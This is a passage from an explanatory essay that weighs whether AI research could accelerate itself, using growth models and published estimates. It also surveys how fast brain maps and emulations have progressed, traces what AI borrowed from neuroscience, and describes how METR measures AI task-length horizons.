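If λ is 1, an r of about 5 means φ is about 0.8. Existing knowledge helped chip designers a great deal, but not quite enough for a constant number of them to sustain exponential growth. Chip research therefore got harder if progress is measured in doublings, but if it is measured in transistors, the typical researcher's yearly contribution rose more than 100,000-fold.

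The brake looks much stronger in the economy as a whole. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022), which reviews the controversy over these findings, reports Bloom and colleagues' estimate that American research productivity halves every 13 years, a fall of about 5.3 percent a year. If the economy's efficiency meanwhile grew by a steady 1.5 percent a year, r would be only about 0.3. The article also quotes a researcher who found "some evidence supporting burden of knowledge perspectives". On this view, each generation of scientists has to learn more before it can add anything, so people specialise more narrowly and need larger teams. Allen and Greaves proposed a similar mechanism for brain science.

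But rising effort does not prove that ideas are running out. *Below the Surface* (2026) points out that chip makers face both physical limits and growing costs, and that the two are hard to separate. A company might hire more engineers because transistors are approaching the size of atoms, or because factories have become more expensive to run. *Below the Surface* also warns about measuring science by the number of papers published. That number has grown exponentially, but so has the number of scientists. After adjusting for shared authorship, the average scientist publishes no more than before, and mostly somewhat less.

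None of these studies measures r for neuroscience. The history of chips shows that progress can stay rapid for half a century even as research gets harder, but only if companies keep hiring researchers.

### When AI does the research

AI could remove the limit on the number of researchers. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of computers, and that an improvement in the technology raises the amount of research they do in proportion. Then S grows with A, and the model becomes

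dA/dt = θ · A^(λ+φ).

The outcome now depends on whether λ + φ is above or below 1. For any φ below 1, this is the same as whether r is above or below 1. The table shows three cases, each starting with growth of 10 percent a year.

| Year | λ + φ = 0.5 | λ + φ = 1 | λ + φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
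| 20 | 4.0 | 7.4 | Infinite |

In the last column, each improvement speeds up research by more than enough to offset the added difficulty of the next, so growth keeps accelerating and the formula gives infinity after 20 years. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the model must fail before then, but it is still useful for judging whether progress would speed up or slow down. For the first five years, an observer would have trouble telling the three cases apart.

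The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design better machines, and that this would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. In this model an explosion is not certain and depends on the values of λ and φ. If λ is 1 and φ is −1, as in the earlier example, machines that do all the research produce only the same absolute improvement every year. With the values for chips, λ + φ would be 1.8 and progress would explode. Chips have helped engineers design better chips for decades without an explosion because they took over only some of the engineers' work.

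This weakens one of the best-known objections to an explosion. The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that an explosion depends on implausible assumptions about growth, partly because good ideas become harder to find. But λ + φ can be above 1 even when φ is well below 1 and ideas are getting harder to find, so the objection only works if they get harder to find quickly enough.

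Thorstad's other objections do not depend on φ. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that its defenders haven't supplied it. He argues that whichever part of a process improves most slowly is likely to limit the whole process, and that computers will run into physical limits. He also argues that performance tends to rise far more slowly than the resources used to improve it. Chess programs, for instance, need exponentially more computing power to gain rating points at a steady rate.

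The chess example is ambiguous. Under the standard rating system, every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Whether a 400-point gain is a small or large improvement depends on what the program is used for. The bottleneck argument is stronger, and researchers who model AI research now make bottlenecks a central part of their models.

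In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) cite Thorstad for the view that sustained explosive growth is a strong assumption. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, which they describe as more capable than large organisations of people.) They write that friction in finite natural systems usually slows growth long before it becomes infinite, producing an S-curve. Nobody knows at what point that would happen in AI research. They still think AI might speed up its own progress over the next few years.

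### Estimates for AI research

AI has better measurements than neuroscience, so economists have started to estimate whether its r is above 1. To do this, they have to separate improvements in software from the spending that funds them. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year, computing hardware gets 1.5 times better per dollar, companies spend 2.5 times as much on it as the year before, and better algorithms let the same hardware do about 3 times as much. Together these multiply AI's effective computing power by about 11 a year, which they round down to 10. Most economists who ask whether AI research could accelerate on its own hold the number of computers fixed, so that only better algorithms can add to effective computing power.

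Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, criticizes the simple model for treating research effort as just a total. The model implies that enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one, so some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible. By the same reasoning, many copies of a weak AI may not replace a strong one.

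He therefore divides AI's contribution in two. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster but still has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same computers have to spread their work over more tasks, and the supply of AI researchers doesn't grow. An acceleration that sustains itself needs both ratios to be above 1:

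r_E = (growth of efficiency) / (growth of research effort)

r_C = (rate at which the human-only share shrinks) / [(1 − σ) × (growth of research effort)].

The symbol σ measures how easily one research task can substitute for another. At σ = 0 every task is indispensable, so AI has to take over tasks faster to keep people from slowing down the research as a whole.

Tadepalli combines several estimates of how quickly the computing needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen, and finds that efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold a year. He measures research effort by the number of staff at leading AI companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency has grown 1.07 times as fast as staff, so r_E is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

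The share of research tasks that AI can do is harder to observe. Tadepalli infers its growth from the non-profit METR's measurements of the longest software and research tasks that AI can complete half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. He estimates that each time the length of the longest tasks doubles, AI becomes able to do about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. After removing the growth that came from using more computing, he gets an r_C of 3.45.

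Both figures are very uncertain, so he drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges that cover the published estimates.

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both ratios above 1: self-sustaining acceleration | 49% |
| Only capability above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

The figure in the first line depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose for inputs that nobody knows well, and he warns that it "is not the probability" that AI progress will explode. He is more confident in the finding that efficiency is the lower of the two ratios in 80 percent of the simulations. The outcome also depends most on which estimate of efficiency is right. Acceleration becomes self-sustaining in none of the fifth of simulations in which efficiency rises most slowly, and in 85 percent of the fifth in which it rises fastest.

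His result also depends on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli counts staff but, as he acknowledges, leaves out the computing used to run experiments and train models. Suppose that staff and experimental computing matter equally, and that experimental computing has grown fourfold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues give for the largest training runs. Staff would then account for less of the past gains in efficiency. If the supply of computers stayed fixed, AI could increase only the staff half of research effort. The equivalent of r_E would fall to about 0.4, far too low for acceleration. The equal weighting is only an illustration, but it shows how much a shortage of computers for experiments could matter.

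Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask a more immediate question, which is whether AI research is sustaining its own acceleration now. Their basic model has two ways in which better algorithms lead to further improvements. Existing algorithms can make new ones easier or harder to find, which is φ again. Better algorithms also make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps with the research. The strength of a route is the product of its steps, so progress accelerates by itself if

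φ + (effect of capability on research) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1.

Each effect is the percentage change that follows from a 1 percent change in its cause. Suppose φ is 0.2, a 1 percent improvement in algorithms makes AI 0.5 percent more capable, and a 1 percent increase in AI capability speeds up research by 0.8 percent. The total is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and progress would slow down unless companies kept adding people or computers. A bottleneck reduces one of the effects. For example, if AI can write code but lacks the judgement to choose good experiments, a shortage of experienced researchers will limit how much research speeds up as AI improves. Shortages of computing power or data could do the same.

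Cunningham and colleagues compare this condition with the evidence by measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research institute Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks. They find that the condition holds if each additional point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate from reports of how much AI speeds up engineers that the actual gain per point has been about 9 percent since AI companies released coding agents, which are programs that write and test code with little supervision. Over ten points, gains of 15 percent per point would make research about four times as productive, while gains of 9 percent would make it about 2.4 times as productive.

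Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not currently accelerating by itself, but that it could start to soon because the gain per point has been rising. They call the 9 percent a rough calculation. Reports from engineers are weak evidence, since people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones. AI might become very good at improving AI algorithms without becoming much better at medicine, law or running a business. Progress could then accelerate within AI companies while most other people noticed little.

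These conclusions are compatible with Tadepalli's, because a process can be too weak to sustain itself now and become strong enough later. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI helps today, when people still do much of the research. Tadepalli asks what happens eventually if past trends in efficiency and capability continue, when AI would do nearly all of it.

Anthropic has tried to measure directly how much of its research AI has taken over. Tadepalli reports that the company sorted its research on models into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. Anthropic published only the overall shares, not the list of tasks or their ratings, so he could not use the list in his own estimate.

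Automating a large share of research need not make it much faster. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the other three quarters at their usual speed, research would go 1 / 0.75 = 1.33 times as fast. To double the pace this way, AI would have to do half of the work, and to increase it tenfold, AI would have to do 90 percent.

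## Has AI advanced by learning how brains and people think?

Neither Kurzweil nor Allen and Greaves measured how fast knowledge of the brain was growing. One partial measure is the size of connectomes, maps of the neurons in a nervous system or brain region and their connections. These maps have grown enormously since 1986, but it is much less clear that understanding of the brain has grown with them, or that AI researchers have made much use of the maps or that understanding.

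### How fast brain maps have grown

To make a connectome, researchers usually preserve a brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph each slice with an electron microscope and trace every neuron from slice to slice. John White and colleagues published the first one, of the worm *C. elegans*, in 1986. Their computer had 64 kilobytes of memory, which was too little for the task, so they traced the neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens. The project took 15 years, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). Another team took 12 years to map the brain of a fruit fly larva (Live Science, *1st complete map of an insect's brain contains 3,016 neurons*).

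| Published | What the map covers | Neurons | Synapses (contacts between neurons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Worm, whole nervous system | 302 | about 5,000 |
| 2023 | Fruit fly larva, brain | 3,016 | 548,000 |
| 2024 | Adult female fruit fly, brain | 139,255 | about 50 million |
| 2025 | Mouse, one cubic millimetre of visual cortex | about 120,000 | 523 million |
| 2026 | Adult male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | over 166,000 | 125 million |

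The mouse map, by the MICrONS consortium, covers about 0.2 percent of a mouse's brain, and people have checked only a small fraction of its neurons. The male fly's map appeared in September 2026, and *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) calls it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. A young zebrafish's map may come next. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* describes a draft that has about 140,000 neurons and includes recordings of the same fish's brain activity as it behaved. Checking the draft will take about 35 person-years.

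Between the worm and the adult fly brain of 2024, the largest complete map grew 461-fold in 38 years. Its doubling time was therefore

38 / log₂(461) ≈ 4.3 years.

At that pace, a complete map of a mouse brain would arrive in the early 2060s and one of a human brain around 2107. Counting synapses gives a shorter doubling time of just under three years, which would bring the human map forward to the 2080s.

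An exponential curve can always be drawn through two points, but this one doesn't fit the map that came between them. The number of neurons in the largest complete map grew tenfold in 37 years, then 46-fold in one. The jump was less sudden than the complete maps alone suggest, because a partial map of an adult fly's brain, with 25,000 neurons, had appeared in 2020. Even so, growth seems to have come in jumps rather than steadily, so its doubling time is a poor basis for predicting a date 80 years away.

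Neural networks are one reason brain mapping has sped up recently, a feedback that Kurzweil predicted. In 2018, a person needed 11.2 hours on average to reconstruct one fly neuron. For the 2024 map, software did the first tracing and people needed about 19 minutes per neuron to correct it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the worm to roughly $100 for recent zebrafish work.

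Mapping a whole human brain is still a long way off. At $100 per neuron, it would cost $8.6 trillion. Checking the map at the speed of the 2024 fly project would take about 20 million person-years, and mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace. A cheaper method may replace the microscope. Technology Networks' *RNA Barcoding Technique Maps Brain Circuits* describes one that tags each neuron with a molecular barcode and finds connected pairs by sequencing the barcodes that end up together. So far it has mapped just over 1,000 mouse neurons.

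A map also shows only the wiring, so researchers need recordings to find out what the neurons do. The amount of activity they can record at once has grown about 100-fold since 2008, doubling roughly every two and a half years. But nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's nervous system, and they are too slow to catch every signal.

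### What the maps let people simulate

The worm is the fairest test of whether understanding of brains has kept pace with mapping them, because biologists have had a map of its neural wiring for 40 years. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, can make a simulated worm crawl. BAAIWorm, from 2024, also lets the simulated body and surroundings affect the neurons. It models 136 neurons in fine detail and reproduces the zigzag path of a worm approaching food. Neither simulation learns, although real worms learn to associate smells with food or danger.

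The wiring map doesn't include the strengths of the worm's connections, so BAAIWorm's developers had to adjust them until the model's activity resembled recordings from real worms. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence that the model's internal workings match the worm's. Signals also often travel differently from what the map would predict, as other researchers found when they stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured the response across more than 23,000 pairs of neurons. One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that includes the worm's neuropeptides, an important family of such chemicals.

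Another group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms without modeling the biology. The networks predicted activity well for about 20 time steps, or roughly 14 seconds. The researchers estimate that reaching 180 steps would take recordings from about 8,400 worms, which is 30 times as much data for predictions that reach nine times as far.

The fly has done better. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the 2024 map into a working model with very few assumptions. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is

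strength = W × sⱼ × nᵢⱼ.

Here n is the number of synapses in the map, and s is +1 if neuron j excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them, which software had predicted from the images. W is a single constant for the whole brain. Shiu and colleagues set it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons made a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

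The model then predicted which other neurons take part in feeding and in cleaning the antennae, and 91 percent of 164 predictions agreed with experiments on real flies. That is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, and it is good evidence that wiring alone determines a lot in these circuits. However, these circuits are favourable cases, with short paths from a sense organ to a muscle. The model's neurons are silent until someone stimulates them, and its connections never change, so it cannot form a memory. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, adds that every neuron in the model has the same threshold and timing, because nobody can measure these for each cell.

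In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body and announced a fly that walks, grooms and eats. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes the company's co-founder calling it the first embodied "whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors". The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon had at the time released code for the brain model but not for its link to the body, which was the new part. Eon also plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. To map one by then, researchers would have to double the size of the largest brain map about every 12 weeks.

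After the map of the male fly's neural connections, or connectome, came out, hobbyists produced videos of fly brains playing Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber. For *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) looked at the code where he could find it. The Beat Saber player had learned one song, couldn't play others, and made little use of visual input. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, and that program produced most of the behavior. Mineault concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly, and that getting an intact connectome to turn sensations into movements is still a research problem.

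Zanichelli and colleagues would agree. They use "emulation" only for a model that produces the right behaviour through the same internal causes as the original. They scored published brain models on ten dimensions, and none did well on all ten. They also say that inferring what neurons do from their structure is an unsolved problem, which is close to what Allen and Greaves said about birds and anatomy in 2011.

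This slow progress may be due to a complexity brake, where each step is harder than the last, or to how few people do the research. By the report's estimate, fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The record of brain models is too limited to show which explanation is right.

### Neuroscience methods on a known machine

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether researchers simply need more data, using a system that was already understood and could provide as much data as they wanted. The system was the MOS 6502, an early home computer chip whose 3,510 transistors engineers had mapped from photographs. They simulated the chip starting up three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, which stood in for an animal's behaviours, and then analysed it with standard neuroscience methods.

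| Method | Result | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one transistor at a time | Some transistors were essential to only one game | They belong to general-purpose circuits, such as adders |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors tracked brightness closely | The ones examined had no direct role in setting brightness |
| Average the activity in each area | Rhythms resembling brain waves | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
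| Test whether activity in one area predicts activity in another | Some real influences between parts of the chip | It missed other influences that engineers know exist |
| Reduce all the activity to six signals | Signals matching the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | How the chip fetches and carries out instructions |

Removing a transistor had no effect in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. A careless researcher might call one of the remaining 385 a "Donkey Kong transistor". Neuroscientists may be tempted to reason the same way when damage to one brain region abolishes one ability. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, an earlier parable, satirizes the same reasoning through a neuropsychologist who studies a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer.

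The chip's map made a perfect simulation possible, which supports Cannon's argument that people can copy a system without understanding it. But the simulation worked only because engineers already knew exactly how a transistor behaves, and nobody knows exactly how each neuron behaves.

Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely from chips to brains, which have far more parallel activity and evolved instead of being designed. They also describe their use of the methods as naive. A good experimenter would have tried simpler programs than *Donkey Kong*. Still, the chip was much easier to study than a brain, with one type of transistor and no randomness, so the result is strong evidence against expecting data alone to produce understanding. Better methods might produce it. Researchers can also see everything inside an artificial neural network, and Lindsey and colleagues had some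 success tracing how one does addition.

### What AI took from brains and psychology

AI's debts to neuroscience are real, but most of them are old. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a simplified nerve cell that fires when enough of its inputs are active. Later versions multiply each input x by a weight w and compute

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b),

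where b shifts the threshold and f converts the sum into an output. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, which learned its weights from its own mistakes. Today's language models still consist largely of such sums.

Backpropagation, the usual way of setting the weights, owes much less to biology. It uses calculus to work out how much each weight contributed to an error, then adjusts all the weights to reduce that error. The biologist Francis Crick objected in 1989 that real neurons have no plausible way of sending such detailed error signals backwards. Neuroscientists still argue about whether the brain does something equivalent.

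Convolutional networks, which dominated computer vision in the 2010s, have the clearest link to brain research. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in cats' visual cortex that respond to an edge at a particular angle in one small part of the view, and others that respond to the same edge over a wider area. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with alternating layers of units modeled on these two kinds of cell. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a related design to read handwritten digits.

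A convolutional network slides one small filter across the whole image. If the filter covers 5 by 5 pixels, it has 25 weights, however many positions it visits. A separate filter for each of 28 by 28 positions would need 19,600 weights. Neurons in the cortex cannot share weights like this, because each has its own connections. Engineers based the layout on the brain, then found a way to run it on a computer with fewer weights.

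Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, came from psychologists' work on animals. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a version that learns from surprises. The program keeps an estimate V of how much reward to expect from each situation, and after each step it calculates

δ = r + γ · V(next situation) − V(current situation).

Here, r is the reward the program just received, and γ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If δ is positive, the result was better than expected and the program raises its estimate.

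Suppose a light always comes just before a drop of juice worth 1, and γ is 1. At first the juice is a surprise, so δ is 1 when it arrives. After training, V is 1 once the light comes on, so the surprise moves to the light and δ at the juice is 1 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't arrive, δ is −1. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz found the same pattern in monkeys' dopamine neurons. They fired at the juice at first and later at the signal for it, and they fell silent when expected juice didn't come. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague linked this firing to δ in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997).

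Here a method from AI explained brain recordings, and the same thing happened two decades later. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind improved their game-playing programs by having them predict a range of possible rewards instead of only the average. Will Dabney and colleagues then looked for this kind of prediction in mice, and reported in 2020 that some dopamine neurons respond as if the predicted reward were large and others as if it were small, so that together they could represent the whole range.

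Reinforcement learning is now a standard part of training language models to reason, but some methods leave out the part that resembles dopamine. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, was trained with a method that doesn't use the estimate V. The model tries several answers to each question, and the method reinforces those that score above the group's average. The method keeps only the older, simpler idea from animal psychology of repeating whatever was rewarded.

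### Where the transformer came from

The transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, has weaker links to the brain. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced it for translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Earlier networks processed a sentence one word at a time, which left much of a modern chip idle. A transformer compares every word with every other word at once, which is not how people read. A text of 1,000 words requires a million comparisons at each layer instead of 1,000 steps in sequence, but chips can do the comparisons in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues justified the design by the amount of computation it needs, its suitability for parallel processing and the ease of linking distant words. None of these reasons comes from neuroscience.

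The word "attention" suggests that the mechanism drew on psychology, and it may have, slightly. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had used it for translation in 2014. In an email that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published ten years later, Bahdanau recalled thinking of how his eyes moved back and forth between two texts when he did translation exercises at school. Bengio suggested the name near the end of the work. Bahdanau's memory of these exercises helped, but it was everyday introspection and required no theory of how people translate.

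Training by prediction also has roots in both the study of people and engineering. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured how predictable English is by asking people to guess the next letter of a text. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in simple sentences and found that it had sorted nouns from verbs without anyone telling it to. The idea that prediction can teach grammar therefore owes something to cognitive science, but it was engineers who decided to try it on a large share of the internet, after finding that bigger networks with more data kept improving.

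Samuel Gershman, who works on both brains and AI, reviewed this history in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024). He concluded that the brain had loosely inspired AI researchers, but that ideas had mostly moved from AI to brain research. In a recent example, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a network with the wiring of the fly's visual system and used standard AI methods to train it to detect movement in film clips. Its simulated neurons developed many of the responses that biologists had measured in real ones, although the training used no recordings from flies.

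### Does knowledge about people help?

Sutton drew a harsher conclusion from 70 years of AI research in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), writing that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first tried to build human knowledge of the subject into their systems. This helped for a while and was satisfying for the researchers. As computers got cheaper, methods based on search and learning performed better, and the built-in knowledge often hindered further progress.

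Go is his best example. The version of DeepMind's AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had first studied human games. AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing itself, starting from the rules, and after three days it beat that version by 100 games to none.

In the essay, Sutton objects to writing the contents of human minds into machines. He wants researchers to build in only the general ability to discover such contents. He doesn't say that psychology is useless to AI, and his own method came partly from animal learning. Even on this narrower reading, the essay counts against Allen and Greaves's premise that understanding must come first, because nobody needed to understand how a Go master thinks in order to beat one.

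Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that AI still relied on human ingenuity, which had moved into the design of the networks. For example, people designed convolutional networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture, rather than leaving the networks to learn this in training. He also doubted that computing would keep getting cheaper. His point about design is right but limited, because building in a filter that slides across the picture takes much less knowledge than describing what a cat looks like.

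Language models fit neither man's view neatly. They use enormous amounts of computing, as Sutton recommends, but they learn from text that people wrote, so they absorb far more human knowledge than programmers could enter by hand. Sutton told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models. AI has therefore learned much more from people's writing than from research into how people think.

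Other researchers believe neuroscience can still contribute to AI. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Demis Hassabis and colleagues wrote that the brain can suggest new methods and validate existing ones. If engineers learn that the brain uses one of their techniques, they have good reason to persist with it. One of the paper's examples is experience replay, in which a program stores past events and learns from them again, much as a rat's brain replays its route through a maze during rest. The comparison is apt, but Long-Ji Lin introduced the technique in 1992 mainly to get more learning out of scarce data.

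*Catalyzing next-generation artificial intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador and colleagues, 2023) argues that AI is weakest at what animals do easily, such as moving through an unpredictable world, and that half a billion years of evolution have produced solutions worth studying. Zador's co-authors include Bengio, LeCun and Konrad Kording, who had earlier tried to understand a microprocessor. The paper proposes an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial beaver would have to build a dam as well as a real one does. Carlos Ribeiro, who worked on the male fly's map, makes a similar case in Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. He points out that the fly performs sophisticated computations with few neurons and little energy, and hopes that studying its wiring will lead to more efficient machines.

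These hopes are reasonable, but testing them requires comparing a brain-inspired design with an ordinary one of the same size. One such test came in 2025, after the company Sapient Intelligence published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a tiny network with 27 million weights. It has a slow part for planning and a fast part for details, which its designers compared to brain regions that work at different speeds. They reported a score of 40 percent on the first version of the ARC puzzles, which is remarkable for a network of that size. The ARC Prize Foundation confirmed a score of 32 percent on its semi-private set. When it replaced the two-speed design with an ordinary transformer of similar size, the score stayed within about five percentage points of the original. Most of the benefit came from letting the network revise its answer repeatedly.

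A few months later Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, dropped the biological reasoning altogether. Her *Less is More* (2025) describes a single small network that repeatedly improves its own answer. It scored 45 percent on the public puzzles with about 7 million weights, a quarter as many as Sapient's model. Sapient's designers may have got a good idea from the brain, but the most brain-like part of their model mattered least to its performance.

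The company Pathway reported a better result for its Dragon Hatchling (2025), a language model in which connections between artificial neurons strengthen with use. At sizes from 10 million to 1 billion weights, it matched a transformer modelled on OpenAI's GPT-2 and trained on the same data. However, GPT-2 dates from 2019, Pathway did its own testing, and models with the same number of weights may need different amounts of computing. Matching an old design is encouraging for a new one, but it gives AI companies little reason to switch.

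### Is learning human thought from data feasible?

All these designs learn from examples. Iris van Rooij and colleagues claim that this can never produce human-like thinking in practice, whatever the design. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), they imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, with perfect data on what people do in each situation and any learning method she likes. She has to find a program of limited length that behaves acceptably slightly more often than chance:

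P(acceptable behaviour) ≥ (acceptable behaviours ÷ possible behaviours) + ε.

If 5 of 100 possible behaviours are acceptable in each situation, guessing succeeds 5 percent of the time, and a program only has to beat that by a small margin. Van Rooij and colleagues prove that a method that could always find such a program in a feasible time could also be used to solve a large class of notoriously hard problems quickly, which nearly all computer scientists believe is impossible. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the systems companies build now are at best "decoys" that imitate human thinking.

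Michael Guerzhoy objected in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. Its "always" covers any pairing of situations and behaviours, including patterns far stranger than anything people do. A repaired proof would need an exact definition of "human-like", which nobody has. It would also have to account for the patterns each learning method finds easier than others, which may include those in human behaviour.

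Problems that are hard in general are often manageable in practice. Engineers who check chip designs routinely solve cases with millions of variables, even though the worst cases of the same problem are infeasible. Without a restriction on the data, van Rooij and colleagues' argument would also seem to rule out learning to read handwritten digits, which LeCun's network did in 1989. Centaur already predicts people's choices far better than chance.

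Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that Centaur is a decoy too. That is a fair point about human-style intelligence, and it doesn't depend on their theorem. But the theorem's standard is behaviour, so a system that meets that standard can't be dismissed for how it does so.

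## Do measured AI abilities grow exponentially?

Whether measured AI abilities grow exponentially depends partly on the scale. The best-known measurement expresses AI's ability in hours of human work, and on that scale ability has grown exponentially. Another combines many test scores into one number, which has risen in a straight line, though it covers much the same models over the same years.

### How METR measures a time horizon

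In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon, the measure of task length that Tadepalli used, which is usually set at a 50 percent success rate. They assembled 170 tasks in software and AI research for METR. A person needs about three seconds to pick out which of four files is a shell script, nine minutes to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and eight hours to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster.

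METR recruited professionals with about five years' experience on average, who made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR had no usable times, researchers estimated the length. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and software marked every attempt as a success or a failure.

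For each model, Kwa and colleagues looked for the curve that best predicts success from the logarithm of task length. One can write it as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the length of the task, β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50 percent horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives one half for any β. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model should succeed on 80 percent of attempts at 15-minute tasks and 20 percent of attempts at four-hour tasks, so its 80 percent horizon is a quarter of its 50 percent horizon. In the real data, 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons.

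METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work for two hours.

### How quickly the horizon doubles

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and measured 14 models again. GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had one of 320 minutes, about 91 times as long. That is 6.51 doublings in 986 days:

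986 / 6.51 ≈ 151 days per doubling.

The doubling time depends on which model one starts from. A later version of GPT-4, from November 2023, had a horizon of 3.6 minutes, so the horizon barely changed in the first eight months. Measured from that version, the doubling time is 116 days. METR reduces this dependence on single models by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons of all models that were leading when they came out.

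| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time gets shorter down each column because horizons grew faster in later years. It also differs between the columns because GPT-4 did worse on the enlarged suite and GPT-5 did much better, which makes the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The two figures since 2019 agree partly because both use the old values for models from before 2023, which METR did not remeasure.

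All six figures describe exponential growth, but they lead to very different forecasts. A horizon that doubles every 197 days grows about 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold. METR has not fitted an S-curve, because it sees no slowdown from which to estimate a ceiling.

### Which parts of the measurement are reliable

The growth rate is much more reliable than any single model's horizon. METR (2026) reported in March that a statistical mistake had inflated recent models' horizons by up to about a fifth. If Opus 4.5's horizon were 20 percent lower, the doubling time since GPT-4 would be 159 days instead of 151. An error that multiplied every horizon by the same factor would not change the doubling time.

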